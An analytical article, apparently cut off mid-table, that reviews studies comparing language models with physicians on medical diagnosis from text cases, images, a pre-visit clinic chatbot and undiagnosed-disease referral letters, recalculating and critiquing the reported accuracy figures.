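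The good final diagnoses are also some evidence against premature closure in the models. Physicians who settle on a diagnosis too early may stay with the wrong disease as new evidence comes in. Each model still had its own flawed differential in the conversation, but it usually went on to name the right disease. This evidence comes only from textbook cases with decisive test results.

**No physicians took the test.** The paper acknowledges that the study wasn't designed to compare models with clinicians, but its discussion contrasts them anyway, and Succi told Medical Economics that models "still cannot reason with limited information the way a doctor can". Nothing in the data supports that. A physician who judged each of eight options correctly 80% of the time would also fail 83% of the questions, and we don't know whether physicians would do better than that. In the most relevant comparison,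 which used only triage information, o1, one of the 21 models, covered the diagnosis in more emergency patients than either internist did. That experiment used the more forgiving kind of score, so it doesn't show that o1 would beat physicians on the MSD questions.

Succi also sees little improvement in differential diagnosis since 2023, and suspects an inherent limit in models that work by predicting patterns. But it is hard to say that progress has stopped. GPT-3.5 got 60% of the decisions right, only 10 points better than tossing a coin for each option, and the newer models get about 75%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the sets of cases overlap but aren't identical, and the scoring may have changed a little.

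Rao and colleagues disabled web search and left optional reasoning settings off, so the study measures the models' baseline performance. Leaving reasoning off matters more for some models than for others, because o1 and DeepSeek-R1 always reason before they answer, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet does so only if the user turns the feature on. Models optimized for reasoning were about 4 points more accurate overall than the others, but differential diagnosis was still their weakest area.

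Reasoning doesn't seem to remove the gap elsewhere either. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), which used cases of leukemia, lymphoma and other blood diseases, GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored 76.3% on diagnosis and 47.3% on the differential.

Susana Manso García, a Spanish family doctor, raises other objections in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026). The cases are public, so the models may have seen them in training, and medical students scored the answers, which introduces some subjectivity. That subjectivity matters more under an all-or-nothing rule. If a model writes that pulmonary embolism is "possible but unlikely", a student has to decide whether that counts as selecting it, and the decision can turn a pass into a failure. Careless marking is unlikely to explain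 the overall result, because each model's scores varied little across its three runs, which different students usually scored. But if the students shared a convention for marking such hedged answers, it could still have shifted every model's failure rate in the same direction.

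## Models and specialist readers diagnosing from images

A reader diagnosing from an image has to notice an abnormality before considering what could cause it. Models could therefore do worse than specialists on images simply because they miss the abnormality and so never list the right diagnosis.

Difficulty reading images seems to be a large part of why models miss diagnoses, at least for models from 2025 and earlier. In a neurology benchmark that gave 16 models five attempts at each case, ten of the models found fewer right diagnoses than senior physicians found in one attempt. The best models in *MEDSYN* listed more right diagnoses than the physicians, but the cases included a detailed written history as well as images. Newer models read scans much better, though few studies measure both how often they list the right diagnosis and how often they choose it on the same images.

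### Fifty scans without a history

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Radiologists and trainees from several institutions submitted cases, and two experienced radiologists picked hard ones with a single clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. The researchers keep the images private, and a reverse image search found no public copies, so the models are unlikely to have memorized the answers.

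Each reader saw one image per case, with no history, and gave one diagnosis. An exact match earned a full point and a partly correct answer half a point. The models ran in their reasoning modes and answered every case three times.

| Reader | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Four board-certified radiologists | 83% | 75–90% |
| Four radiology trainees | 45% | 39–52% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 20–42% |
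| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 19–39% |
| o3 | 23% | 14–33% |
| Grok 4 | 12% | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 0–3% |

The radiologists' 53-point lead over GPT-5 is far too large to be due to chance. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5. It scored 25% at its lowest reasoning setting and 26% at its highest, which took six times as long.

The trainees' overall score of 45% is less certain. They averaged 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, and no weighting of those three scores can produce 45%. Weighted by the number of cases, the average is 56%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which matters for a later claim that a model has overtaken trainees.

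Because each reader gave only one diagnosis, the exam has no coverage score, but a rough estimate is possible. The radiologists must have thought of the right diagnosis in at least about 83% of cases, since they named it. If GPT-5 had come up with it equally often, its selection rate would have been only 36% (30/83). On written NEJM cases, the selection rates of AMIE, GPT-4, o1-preview and o3 ranged from 49% to 71%. Unless GPT-5 chooses far worse from images than those models did from text, it failed to come up with the right diagnosis in many of these cases. (The half points make all these figures approximate.)

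Datta and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and found both kinds of error, but didn't count them. One patient had a ureterocele, a swelling where the tube from the kidney enters the bladder. GPT-5 missed the swelling, reported cysts in two normal kidneys, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. Another patient's thigh bone hadn't formed properly near the hip. GPT-5 briefly identified the right features, then returned to its original diagnosis, an abnormally developed hip joint. Choosing better could have corrected the hip diagnosis, but probably not the kidney diagnosis.

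The selection of cases probably makes errors like the one in the kidney case more common. The two radiologists left out cases with a broad differential, where a reader has to weigh several close alternatives, so the exam mainly tests recognition of what is in the image. For comparison, Datta and colleagues cite a study in which o1 scored 59% on exam-style questions from the Radiological Society of North America, about the same as expert radiologists. This result is at least consistent with a weakness at listing diagnoses, because a multiple-choice format would help a model with that weakness.

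### Newer models on the same exam

Two months later, a new Google model did much better on the same 50 cases. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that the model scored 51% through a web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through Google's programming interface. The title's claim holds if the trainees scored 45%, but if they scored 56%, the model was behind them in the first test and about level in the second.

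One of the clearest improvements from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro was on a case of acute appendicitis. GPT-5 did not reliably locate the appendix and went back and forth between Crohn disease and intussusception. Gemini 3 Pro read the scan better, which put the right diagnosis on its list. It located the appendix, described the signs of inflammation around it, and ruled out five similar conditions before naming appendicitis.

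The estimate that suggested GPT-5's coverage was low doesn't suggest the same for Gemini 3 Pro. To score 57% with the radiologists' minimum coverage of 83%, Gemini 3 Pro would need a selection rate of 69%, which is within the range for models on written cases. It still scores below the radiologists, and this could be because it lists the right diagnosis less often, chooses it less often when it is listed, or both.

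The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a second version of the exam with 200 cases and 16 models. Readers now rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

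These points don't directly measure how many diagnoses are correct. A reader who is always fully confident and right 75% of the time would score 1,000, as would one who is right half the time and says "I don't know" for the rest.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models and nearly matched the radiologists. It had trailed them by at least 26 points on the original 50 cases, so most of the change probably comes from the new cases, the new panel or the new rules. Being allowed to say "I don't know" lowers the raw accuracy of a cautious radiologist but not of a model that always guesses. Several models guessed too often, and The Decoder reports that they would have scored much better on the main measure if they had declined to answer more often.

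The lab plans to keep adding new models. RadLE 2.0 is a better test than the original of whether a model hands cases to a radiologist when it should, but neither version measures whether the right diagnosis was among the model's alternatives.

### One attempt and five attempts

*Beyond Classification Accuracy* (Jing, Jia and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring both skills. It introduces Neural-MedBench, a benchmark of 120 neurology cases, each with brain scans and a short written history. "Direct" cases have classic signs, mostly in one type of evidence, while "complex" cases require the reader to combine at least two types.

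The researchers scored 16 models on one attempt and on five. Five senior physicians and five medical students also took the test, but they have only one-attempt scores. These are the results for the two groups and five of the models:

| Reader | Direct, one attempt | Direct, five attempts | Complex, one attempt | Complex, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior physicians | 40.0% | – | 35.0% | – |
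| GPT-5 | 36.7% | 43.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.0% | 50.0% | 15.0% | 38.3% |
| MedGemma | 30.0% | 36.7% | 18.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.0% | 36.7% | 8.3% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.7% | 43.3% | 13.3% | 31.7% |
| Medical students | 3.3% | – | 3.3% | – |

GPT-5 scored 36.7% on the direct cases, compared with the physicians' 40.0%. There were only 30 direct cases, so it was one case behind. On the 60 complex cases it was four behind. In the paper's discussion, MedGemma, a medical model from Google, is described as the best model on direct cases, at 30.0%, which contradicts the GPT-5 score in the paper's results.

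Even so, the five-attempt scores show that most of the models had lower coverage than the physicians. The physicians named the right diagnosis in 40.0% of the direct cases, so their coverage was at least that high. Ten of the 16 models scored below 40.0% even with five attempts, so they would still have scored lower than the physicians if they had always chosen the best of their five answers. On the complex cases, ten models again scored below the physicians' one-attempt score, even with five attempts.

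GPT-5 was wrong on its first attempt in 19 direct cases, and in 17 of those it didn't find the right diagnosis within five attempts. It also didn't find it within five attempts in 33 of the 43 complex cases it initially got wrong. Failing to choose the right diagnosis from those it could list therefore explains at most a small share of its errors. GPT-4o did worse both on the first attempt and within five attempts. Of the 60 complex cases, it got only five right on the first attempt and 24 within five.

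The paper describes the score both as five attempts and as a list of five diagnoses, but the two differ slightly. A model that answers five separate times may repeat a diagnosis, whereas a list has to contain five different ones, so the five-attempt score may underestimate how often a list would include the right diagnosis. The model's answers could also vary at random, so a right answer on the fourth attempt doesn't mean that the model ranked that diagnosis fourth.

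The cases may be somewhat unfair to models too, because Jing and colleagues used baseline models to filter out trivial ones. This removes cases that are easy for models, but not necessarily those that are easy for people. The study also reports a single count for each group of five people, so we can't tell how much the physicians differed from one another.

The benchmark's third part simulates a consultation over several turns, in which the reader has to revise the diagnosis as new information comes in. GPT-5 had the highest score, 19.5%, ahead of the senior physicians at 15.0%. Medical students got 6.0% right, and ten of the 16 models did better. These scores don't support Jing and colleagues' argument that students are better at this than models because they correct themselves, while models stick to their first idea.

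The students scored higher in the dialogues than on the direct and complex cases, whereas most models scored lower. But the students gave only three right answers on those 90 cases, so their improvement could easily be due to chance. It is also weak evidence of self-correction, because the dialogues used different questions.

Jing and colleagues reviewed 100 wrong answers from models and classified 51 as failures of reasoning and 27 as failures to see what was in the image. Their category of reasoning failures includes any case where the model saw the key findings but didn't combine them into the right diagnosis. The model could have thought of the right disease and rejected it, or never thought of it at all, so the results are consistent with models failing to list the right diagnosis.

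### Studies that measure only one skill

Other image studies mostly report a single answer, although their terminology can make this easy to miss. *Mind the Rarities* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 open models on DermCase, a set of 6,354 skin cases from published reports. The written questions don't describe the skin's appearance, so the models have to get it from the photographs. Several models had 100% "coverage", but this means only that they gave a differential for every case, whether or not it included the right diagnosis.

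Med-Flamingo, an older medical model, had 100% coverage in this sense but reached the right final diagnosis in 11.0% of cases. The best model, a version of MedGemma, reached it in 26.1%. The study also compares each model's list with a reference list of alternatives. This comparison helps in judging the list as a whole, but doesn't show how often it contained the patient's actual disease. It is hard to say how poor 26.1% is without dermatologists' scores on the same cases.

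The NEJM's Image Challenge, an online picture quiz, has the opposite limitation because it supplies the possible answers and tests only whether the reader can choose the right one. AuntMinnie's *LLMs outperform medical student in solving imaging cases* describes a comparison of four models with 11 human readers, including seven junior faculty radiologists, on 272 of the quiz's radiology cases. Sheng and Shen, in *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge*, compared three models with 16.4 million responses to the quiz. That total is about 60,000 responses per case multiplied by 272 cases, so it must count many people more than once, although Sheng and Shen describe it as 16.4 million physicians.

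### Adding images to a written case

In an earlier study, *Visual-textual integration in LLMs for medical diagnosis* (2024), Agbareia, Omar and colleagues tested how much an image helps a reader who already has the patient's history. They wrote 120 short cases to go with clinical photographs, scans and other medical images. They avoided obvious clues in the text and gave four possible diagnoses for each case. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three primary care physicians answered with the text alone and then with the image as well.

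Agbareia and colleagues report that the physicians improved from 39.5% to 78.8% and GPT-4o from 70.8% to 84.5%. They conclude that the models gained less from the images than the physicians did and may depend heavily on text.

The physicians' improvement was probably smaller than that. With images, they scored 70.7% on the 100 cases from a public image database and 71.7% on the 20 from the NEJM, and those can't average 78.8%. Weighting each set by its number of cases gives these results:

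| Reader | Text only | Text and image | Gain | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three physicians | 41.4% | 70.9% | 29.5 points | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 85.8% | 15.0 points | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% | 70.0% | 7.5 points | 20% |

The physicians gained twice as many points as GPT-4o, but they also had twice as many errors to correct, and both corrected about half of their errors. The unequal gains therefore aren't good evidence that GPT-4o used the images less well than the physicians did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did seem to use them less well, since its score on the 20 NEJM cases fell from 11 correct answers to seven when the image was added.

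GPT-4o's text-only score is more revealing because the researchers wrote the cases so that the image would matter. The physicians did only moderately better than the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-4o got 71% right without the images. It may have picked the most likely disease for someone of that age with that complaint, which is a reasonable way to answer but doesn't show whether it can interpret images. The researchers also used GPT-4 to proofread and validate the cases, which could have made them slightly easier for a closely related model.

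A model given an image can therefore score high mostly by using the text. *Radiology's Last Exam* has an artificial format, but it is worth taking seriously because it provides no history, so models have to diagnose from the image alone.

GPT-4o's lead over the physicians depends on the source of the images. It scored 89% on the public database images, which it could have seen in training, and 70% on the NEJM images, which appeared after its training data ended. The physicians scored about 71% on both. With only 20 NEJM cases, the drop is at most a hint of memorization. The physicians were generalists, and the images included 46 skin conditions, so the study doesn't compare models with specialists. Because it supplied four options, it also doesn't measure coverage for either GPT-4o or the physicians.

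### Radiologists who never saw the scans

Some comparisons with radiologists use text instead of images. In *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models the written history and imaging findings from 1,933 cases in Eurorad, a European library of radiology case reports. Each model named three possible diagnoses. GPT-4o included the right one in 79.6% of cases, and the best open model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, did so in 73.2%.

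Two radiologists took a smaller version of the test, with 60 brain MRI cases from a hospital in Munich. They too read the findings as text and never saw the scans. These are the shares of cases in which each reader's three diagnoses included the right one:

| Reader | Right diagnosis in the top three |
|---|---|
| Neuroradiologist with four years' experience in the field | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% |
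| Radiologist with two years' experience in the field | 75.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.7% |

Kim and colleagues withheld the images to put everyone on equal terms, and acknowledge that radiologists don't work this way. The comparison is a fair test of suggesting diagnoses from a list of findings. But it can't test image reading, because whoever wrote the description had already noticed the abnormality, located it and decided what to call it. A reader who would have missed a small tumor on the scan is told about it in the text. Radiologists also couldn't use the skill they have spent the most time learning.

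The descriptions can also hint at the diagnosis, because the people who wrote the Eurorad reports knew it and may have stressed the features that point to it. The researchers excluded 2,894 of the 4,827 reports they first collected because the model they used to check the descriptions flagged them as mentioning the diagnosis outright. Subtler hints would have been harder to catch. The writer's skill matters too. In the earlier study of brain scans, GPT-4 chose diagnoses more accurately from neuroradiologists' descriptions than from general radiologists'.

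In a study described by OC Academy, five thoracic radiologists and five residents each read 93 difficult chest cases, chose a diagnosis and wrote down what they saw. Gemini 3 Pro then ranked five possible diagnoses using only their descriptions. This is a sensible way to test a model as a radiologist's assistant, but the model receives no information about anything the radiologist overlooks.

GPT-4o's results suggest how much written findings help. It included the right diagnosis among three in 76.7% of the Munich cases. On the direct cases in Neural-MedBench, where it had to read the scans itself, it found the right diagnosis within five attempts in 36.7%. Neural-MedBench deliberately uses hard cases, so some of that 40-point difference is due to difficulty. But if even half of it comes from having to read the scans, the model has a problem that choosing better among the diagnoses it lists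 can't fix.

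## Diagnoses for real patients: a pre-visit chatbot and undiagnosed-disease referrals

Most of the studies so far used cases with an established answer, often written up by someone who knew it. Two others tested models on information patients or their clinicians gave before anyone had settled on a diagnosis. In the first, Google's AMIE chatbot questioned patients at a Boston clinic a few days before their appointments. Its list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. In the second, Dr. CaBot read referral letters about patients whose own doctors couldn't explain their illness. It listed the specific diagnosis for half of the patients whom specialists later diagnosed, nearly always ranking it first.

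Neither study shows whether models choose better or worse than physicians. At the clinic, physicians could read AMIE's list before making their own diagnoses, and those diagnoses often became the reference answer. In the other study, no physician read the same letters as Dr. CaBot.

### A chatbot before the appointment

*The Lancet* published the clinic study in October 2026, seven months after the preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. Schaekermann (2026), one of the study's senior authors, confirms in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* that the chatbot was AMIE. This version ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, with no extra medical training. After 50 chats, the researchers switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses had become slow, so the results combine both models.

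The patients had booked urgent appointments at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the hospital where o1 was tested on emergency patients. Clinic staff had judged that none needed emergency care. The study excluded patients who were pregnant or had mental health complaints, and participants needed a laptop or desktop computer. Of the 114 patients who started a chat, 100 finished it and 98 then saw a physician or nurse practitioner.

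AMIE questioned the patients much as it had questioned the actors, updating its list of possible diagnoses as it went. It then summarized the history so the patient could correct it, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The researchers sent the transcript, including the list, to whoever would see the patient. AMIE couldn't examine the patients or look at their medical records.

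Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who hadn't seen AMIE's output read the patient's chart, including later tests and specialists' notes, and agreed on the most reasonable final diagnosis. Two of them then scored AMIE's list on the Bond scale, counting a 4 or 5 as a success:

| Entries counted | Patients with the final diagnosis | Share of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 55 | 56.1% |
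| First two | 68 | 69.4% |
| First three | 73 | 74.5% |
| First five | 83 | 84.7% |
| First seven | 88 | 89.8% |

Entries after the seventh added no further successes. The selection rate is 55/88, or 63%. Of the 88 successful lists, 80 scored a 5, meaning an exact match.

### Who decides what the patient had

Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that AMIE's suggestions matched the "eventual confirmed diagnosis" in more than half of cases. That figure counts only AMIE's first choice, and "confirmed" is too strong, because many primary care patients get better before anyone finds out exactly what they had. In NEJM conference cases, by contrast, pathology usually settles the diagnosis.

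A test confirmed the final diagnosis for 46 of the 98 patients. Another 17 had seen a specialist but had no confirming test. For the other 35, the final diagnosis was the judgment of the clinician they had seen, with no test or specialist involved.

An uncertain reference answer can lower or raise a model's score. Suppose physicians are right about 80 of 100 patients, and their diagnoses become the reference answers. A model that is right about every patient will match only 80 of them, while a model that repeats the physicians' diagnoses will match all 100. The physicians will also score 100%, so comparing their score with a model's would not show which is more accurate.

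AMIE may have benefited from this, because clinicians could read its list before they made a diagnosis. They returned surveys for 60 visits and had read the transcript or summary before 44 of them. In 25 of those 44, they thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. If AMIE suggested a pinched nerve and the physician was persuaded, the physician would write "pinched nerve" in the chart and AMIE would get credit for predicting it. Hiding AMIE's output from the three internists doesn't solve this, because AMIE could already have influenced the chart they were reading.

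AMIE did slightly better on the 52 patients without a confirming test than on the 46 with one, as you'd expect if AMIE had influenced the diagnoses. But the difference wasn't significant, and conditions that need no test may just be easier to recognize. Even if a fifth of the 35 untested judgments were wrong, correcting those seven could change AMIE's accuracy by at most about seven points.

### Back pain, rashes and sore throats

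Half of the patients had back or neck pain, or a skin, joint, ear, nose, throat or upper respiratory problem. Anyone's list of the common causes of back pain will often include the right one, so 90% coverage is less impressive here than it would be on NEJM cases.

AMIE's list was often accurate very early in the chat, according to an automated rater, which suggests that the patient's complaint and a few basic facts were sometimes enough. The researchers could test this by having AMIE write a list from only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. Comparing that list's coverage with that of the list written after the full chat would show how much the conversation added.

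In the 55 chats that ended with the right first choice, AMIE's accuracy improved as the patient said more. In the others, it ended about where it had started. The researchers compare this to premature closure in physicians, but sorting the chats by how they ended makes some of this difference inevitable. AMIE became more confident in both groups, so its confidence wouldn't help a physician tell a right first choice from a wrong one.

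The patients were probably also easier to diagnose than the clinic's usual patients. Only 8% fell into a catch-all category for rare and complex conditions, compared with 20.5% of all the clinic's urgent visits over the same period. They were younger too, perhaps because they had to be comfortable typing to a chatbot on a computer.

### How the clinicians compared

The preprint compares AMIE with the clinicians using internists' ratings of their differential diagnoses, and doesn't give the clinicians' top-1 accuracy. Three internists rated each patient's two lists without being told which was AMIE's, and the middle rating counted. The lists were equally good for 67 patients, the clinician's was better for 18, and AMIE's was better for 13. When the internists rated each list separately on a five-point scale, AMIE's received one of the top two ratings for 81 patients and the clinicians' for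 90. The difference in these ratings was not significant.

For these ratings, the panel usually saw only the top of AMIE's list. To hide which list was AMIE's, the researchers cut both to the length of the shorter one, which was usually the clinician's. If a clinician had recorded two diagnoses, the panel saw only AMIE's first two, which included the final diagnosis for only 69% of all the patients.

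The clinicians also had far more information than AMIE, which had only the chat. They could examine the patient, look up past records and read AMIE's transcript. Similar ratings are therefore a good result for AMIE, but they don't show that it would match clinicians working without its help, since some of them may have written better lists because of it.

The blinding was only partly successful. The panel guessed which output was AMIE's in 84% of cases and was right in 59% of all cases. About 70% of its guesses were therefore correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

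The panel rated the clinicians' plans for tests and treatment as significantly more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. The researchers suggest that because AMIE had less information about each patient, it reasonably kept more possibilities open and so proposed more investigation.

The existing data may allow a more direct comparison. The survey after each visit asked the clinician for a numbered list of possible diagnoses. Scoring those lists the way AMIE's were scored would give the clinicians' coverage and selection rate. The comparison would be fairest in cases where a test had confirmed the diagnosis and the clinician hadn't read AMIE's transcript. There would be very few of these, because only 16 surveys came from clinicians who said they hadn't read it.

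### What the safety monitoring found

An internist watched every chat live and could stop it if someone was at risk of harm, the chat caused serious distress, the chat could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. None of the 100 chats had to be stopped, but the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be about 3%.

According to the preprint, the supervisors addressed patients three times: once to rule out an emergency by asking about symptoms, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

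News reports on the *Lancet* version give a higher count. Hits Radio mentions one made-up statement and five chats in which clinical information was added. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) says that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats. The published version may count more kinds of intervention.

One doctor later rated a chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and made the patient anxious. In most of the other studies, only researchers saw the model's list, so an alarming wrong entry did no harm, but an unlikely and frightening diagnosis can distress patients who read the list themselves.

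The monitoring can't show whether AMIE would recognize an emergency, because the clinic had already screened out emergency patients, as it would have the man with the torn aorta.

The researchers write that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the UK's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study can't show how safe the chatbot would be without a doctor supervising every chat and speaking to the patient afterwards. She also wants larger, independent studies that compare such tools with current care. Google's parent company paid for this study, which had no group of patients who went without the chatbot.

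### Seventy-two referral letters

The Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a research program of the US National Institutes of Health, takes patients whose illness remains unexplained after extensive testing. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) gave Dr. CaBot 72 letters from clinicians referring patients to the network. The system is named after Richard Cabot, who introduced the NEJM conference cases.

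Dr. CaBot is a language model with search tools. For these letters, the model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The system first finds two similar conference cases and gives the model the experts' discussions of them. The model can then search about 1.6 million abstracts from medical journals, up to 25 times, before it writes its differential.

A genetic counselor compared each differential with the network's own conclusion and discussed difficult cases with a colleague. The network had evaluated and diagnosed 26 of the patients. For the other 46, it had only suggested a diagnosis after reviewing their records. These results count only matches on the specific disease or gene:

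| Letters | Listed | Ranked first | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 patients the network diagnosed | 13 (50%) | 12 (46%) | 92% |
| 46 patients with only a suggested diagnosis | 33 (72%) | 21 (46%) | 64% |

The first row is the better measure of accuracy, because the second shows only how often CaBot agreed with a hypothesis. The second row's higher coverage doesn't mean that CaBot was right more often, since CaBot and the network's reviewers both worked from written records and could have been misled in the same way. Both differences between the rows could also be due to chance, and the 92% selection rate comes from only 13 patients.

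The paper's abstract combines the two groups and reports that CaBot identified the working diagnosis in 50 of the 72 cases (69%). But that total includes answers that got only the broad category of disease right. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 46 cases (64%).

The paper also reports 35 correct first choices, but this total combines 14 broad-category matches among the diagnosed patients with 21 specific matches among the others. Counting only specific matches in both groups gives 33 of 72, or 46%.

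### Letters that already name the answer

A referral letter can include diseases that earlier doctors suspected, and one of those may be the right diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues therefore report separate results for 26 letters that didn't mention the diagnosis. CaBot listed the specific disease or gene for eight of them (31%) and ranked the correct diagnosis first for six (23%). These 26 cases are not the same as the 26 patients the network diagnosed, although the two groups may overlap.

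If the other 46 letters all mentioned the diagnosis, CaBot listed it for 38 of them (83%), and most of its successes came from letters that already named the diagnosis.

Those successes could still be useful, because a letter might mention several suspected diseases and the referring clinician may not have been able to pick the right one. But they don't show that CaBot can think of a diagnosis nobody had considered. The eight successes out of 26 are much better evidence of that, although the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 52%. These 26 letters were probably harder in other ways too, since a disease that no earlier doctor had suspected is likely to be rarer or to have less typical symptoms.

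As with the later notes in the emergency experiment, the score partly reflects how well the model used someone else's ideas. A physician would use those ideas too, so the letters are a realistic test of giving a second opinion but a poor test of diagnosing from the findings alone.

### Why the physicians' score isn't zero

CaBot named diseases in patients whom their own doctors had failed to diagnose, but this doesn't show that it beat the physicians, because patients reach the network only after their doctors have failed. Suppose two equally good readers can each solve half of a set of cases, and one reader's success on a case doesn't change the other's chance of solving it. If researchers test the second reader only on the cases the first one missed, the second will solve half of those and the first will have solved none.

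Another physician reading the same letters might also have solved some of the cases. In some, the letter mentioned the right disease, so the referring clinician had evidently thought of it. CaBot can't be fairly compared with the network's specialists on the 26 diagnosed cases either, because a case was in that group only if the specialists had solved it. The specialists could also order new tests, while CaBot had only the letter.

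A fair comparison would give the letters to clinical geneticists who didn't know the patients, let them search the same literature, and score their lists by the same rules. It should also include patients who never got a diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues excluded letters that had no reference diagnosis, so their study can't show how often using CaBot would have led to such patients being tested for the wrong disease.

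## The studies compared on one scale

The studies give mixed evidence that models are worse than physicians at choosing the right diagnosis once they have listed it. AMIE and unaided physicians ranked the right diagnosis first about equally often when it was on their lists. In most of the older comparisons that allow the same calculation, clinicians did this more often than the model, but the clinicians were few and the models are now out of date. None of the comparisons below tests both a 2026 model and physicians on listing the right diagnosis and then choosing it from their own lists.

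### Coverage, final accuracy and the gap

The table adds two studies to the cases covered so far. *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* (Mao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with 50 specialists on the records of 75 patients admitted to a Chinese hospital with rare diseases. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared eight physicians with four recent models, all questioning simulated patients in Polish. The table leaves out a fifth system from that study, made by a company that employs several of Nkansah's co-authors.

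In each pair of numbers, the model's is first and the physicians' is second. Scores are rounded percentages, gaps are in percentage points, and a dash or an empty cell means the study didn't measure that value. The first row shows *MEDSYN*.

| Model and cases | Evidence | Physicians | Final choice | What counts as a match | Coverage | Final accuracy | Gap | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
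| Claude Opus 4.5, 398 difficult journal cases | History and images | Two senior physicians, one joint answer | Four supplied options | Very close (list), exact (choice) | 85 / 77 | 65 / 72 | 20 / 5 | |
| AMIE, 302 NEJM conference cases | Text (physicians also saw images) | 20 internists, unaided | First on own list | Exact | 59 / 34 | 29 / 16 | 30 / 18 | 49 / 47 |
| GPT-4, 75 rare-disease admissions | Hospital records | 50 specialists, unaided | First on own list | The specific disease | 67 / 48 | 37 / 41 | 29 / 7 | 56 / 85 |
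| o1-preview, 143 NEJM conference cases | Text | None on the full set | First on own list | Exact | 78 / – | 52 / – | 26 / – | 66 / – |
| o1, 76 emergency patients at triage | Text of the record | Two internists | Not scored | Very close | 67 / 55 and 50 | | | |
| 21 models, 29 textbook cases (PrIME-LLM) | Text, with test results added before the final question | None | Separate question | Every option right | | 60–91 / – | | |
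| GPT-5, 50 scans | One image, no history | Four radiologists | The only diagnosis given | Exact, with half credit for partly right | | 30 / 83 | | |
| GPT-5, 60 complex neurology cases | Scans and a short history | Five senior physicians | First of five attempts | Right diagnosis | 45 / – | 28 / 35 | 17 / – | |
| AMIE, 98 clinic patients | Chat with the patient | The clinic's own, not scored this way | First on own list | Very close | 90 / – | 56 / – | 34 / – | 63 / – |
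| Dr. CaBot, 26 patients with a diagnosis from the network | Referral letter | None | First on own list | Specific disease or gene | 50 / – | 46 / – | 4 / – | 92 / – |
| Four 2026 models, 150 simulated consultations | Text chat | Eight physicians | First diagnosis | Same condition | | 67–79 / 57 | | |

Only the first three rows have both scores for both groups, and their results differ. AMIE's gap is wider than the physicians' because it listed the right diagnosis more often. In the other two rows, the model's gap is much wider than the physicians', and the model also chose the right diagnosis less often than they did.

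The AMIE result holds when the physicians work in their own field. On the 159 internal medicine cases, McDuff and colleagues' figures give a selection rate of 45% for both AMIE and the unaided internists. The internists were much worse than AMIE at choosing in pediatrics (27% against 67%) and slightly better in neurology (54% against 48%), but those sets are small.

*MEDSYN*'s small physician gap is harder to interpret because readers didn't choose from their own lists. If they had, and the same matching rule applied to both scores, no reader could have chosen the right diagnosis more often than they listed it. Seven of the 18 models did so on the Chinese cases. Med-Mantis, a small medical model, listed the right diagnosis in 9% of those cases and chose it in 26%, about what random guessing would achieve.

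Some of the paper's figures for weak models are also inconsistent. It reports an English coverage of 51.89% and an average list score of 1.78 for the smallest DeepSeek model. If 52% of the lists scored at least 4, the average must be at least 2.08. This casts doubt on the 20-point average gap across all the models, but not on the comparison between the best models and the physicians, because the figures for the four leading models are consistent.

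### Ten older comparisons

*Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* (Shan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 30 studies with 4,762 cases. Ten of the studies report how often both models and physicians listed the right diagnosis and how often they chose it, which is enough to calculate selection rates. The models are GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard, an early Google chatbot. Where a study reports several list lengths, the table uses the longest.

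| Cases | Clinicians | Right diagnosis listed (model / clinicians) | Right diagnosis first | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 radiology patients | 1 | 96 / 100 | 54 / 100 | 56 / 100 |
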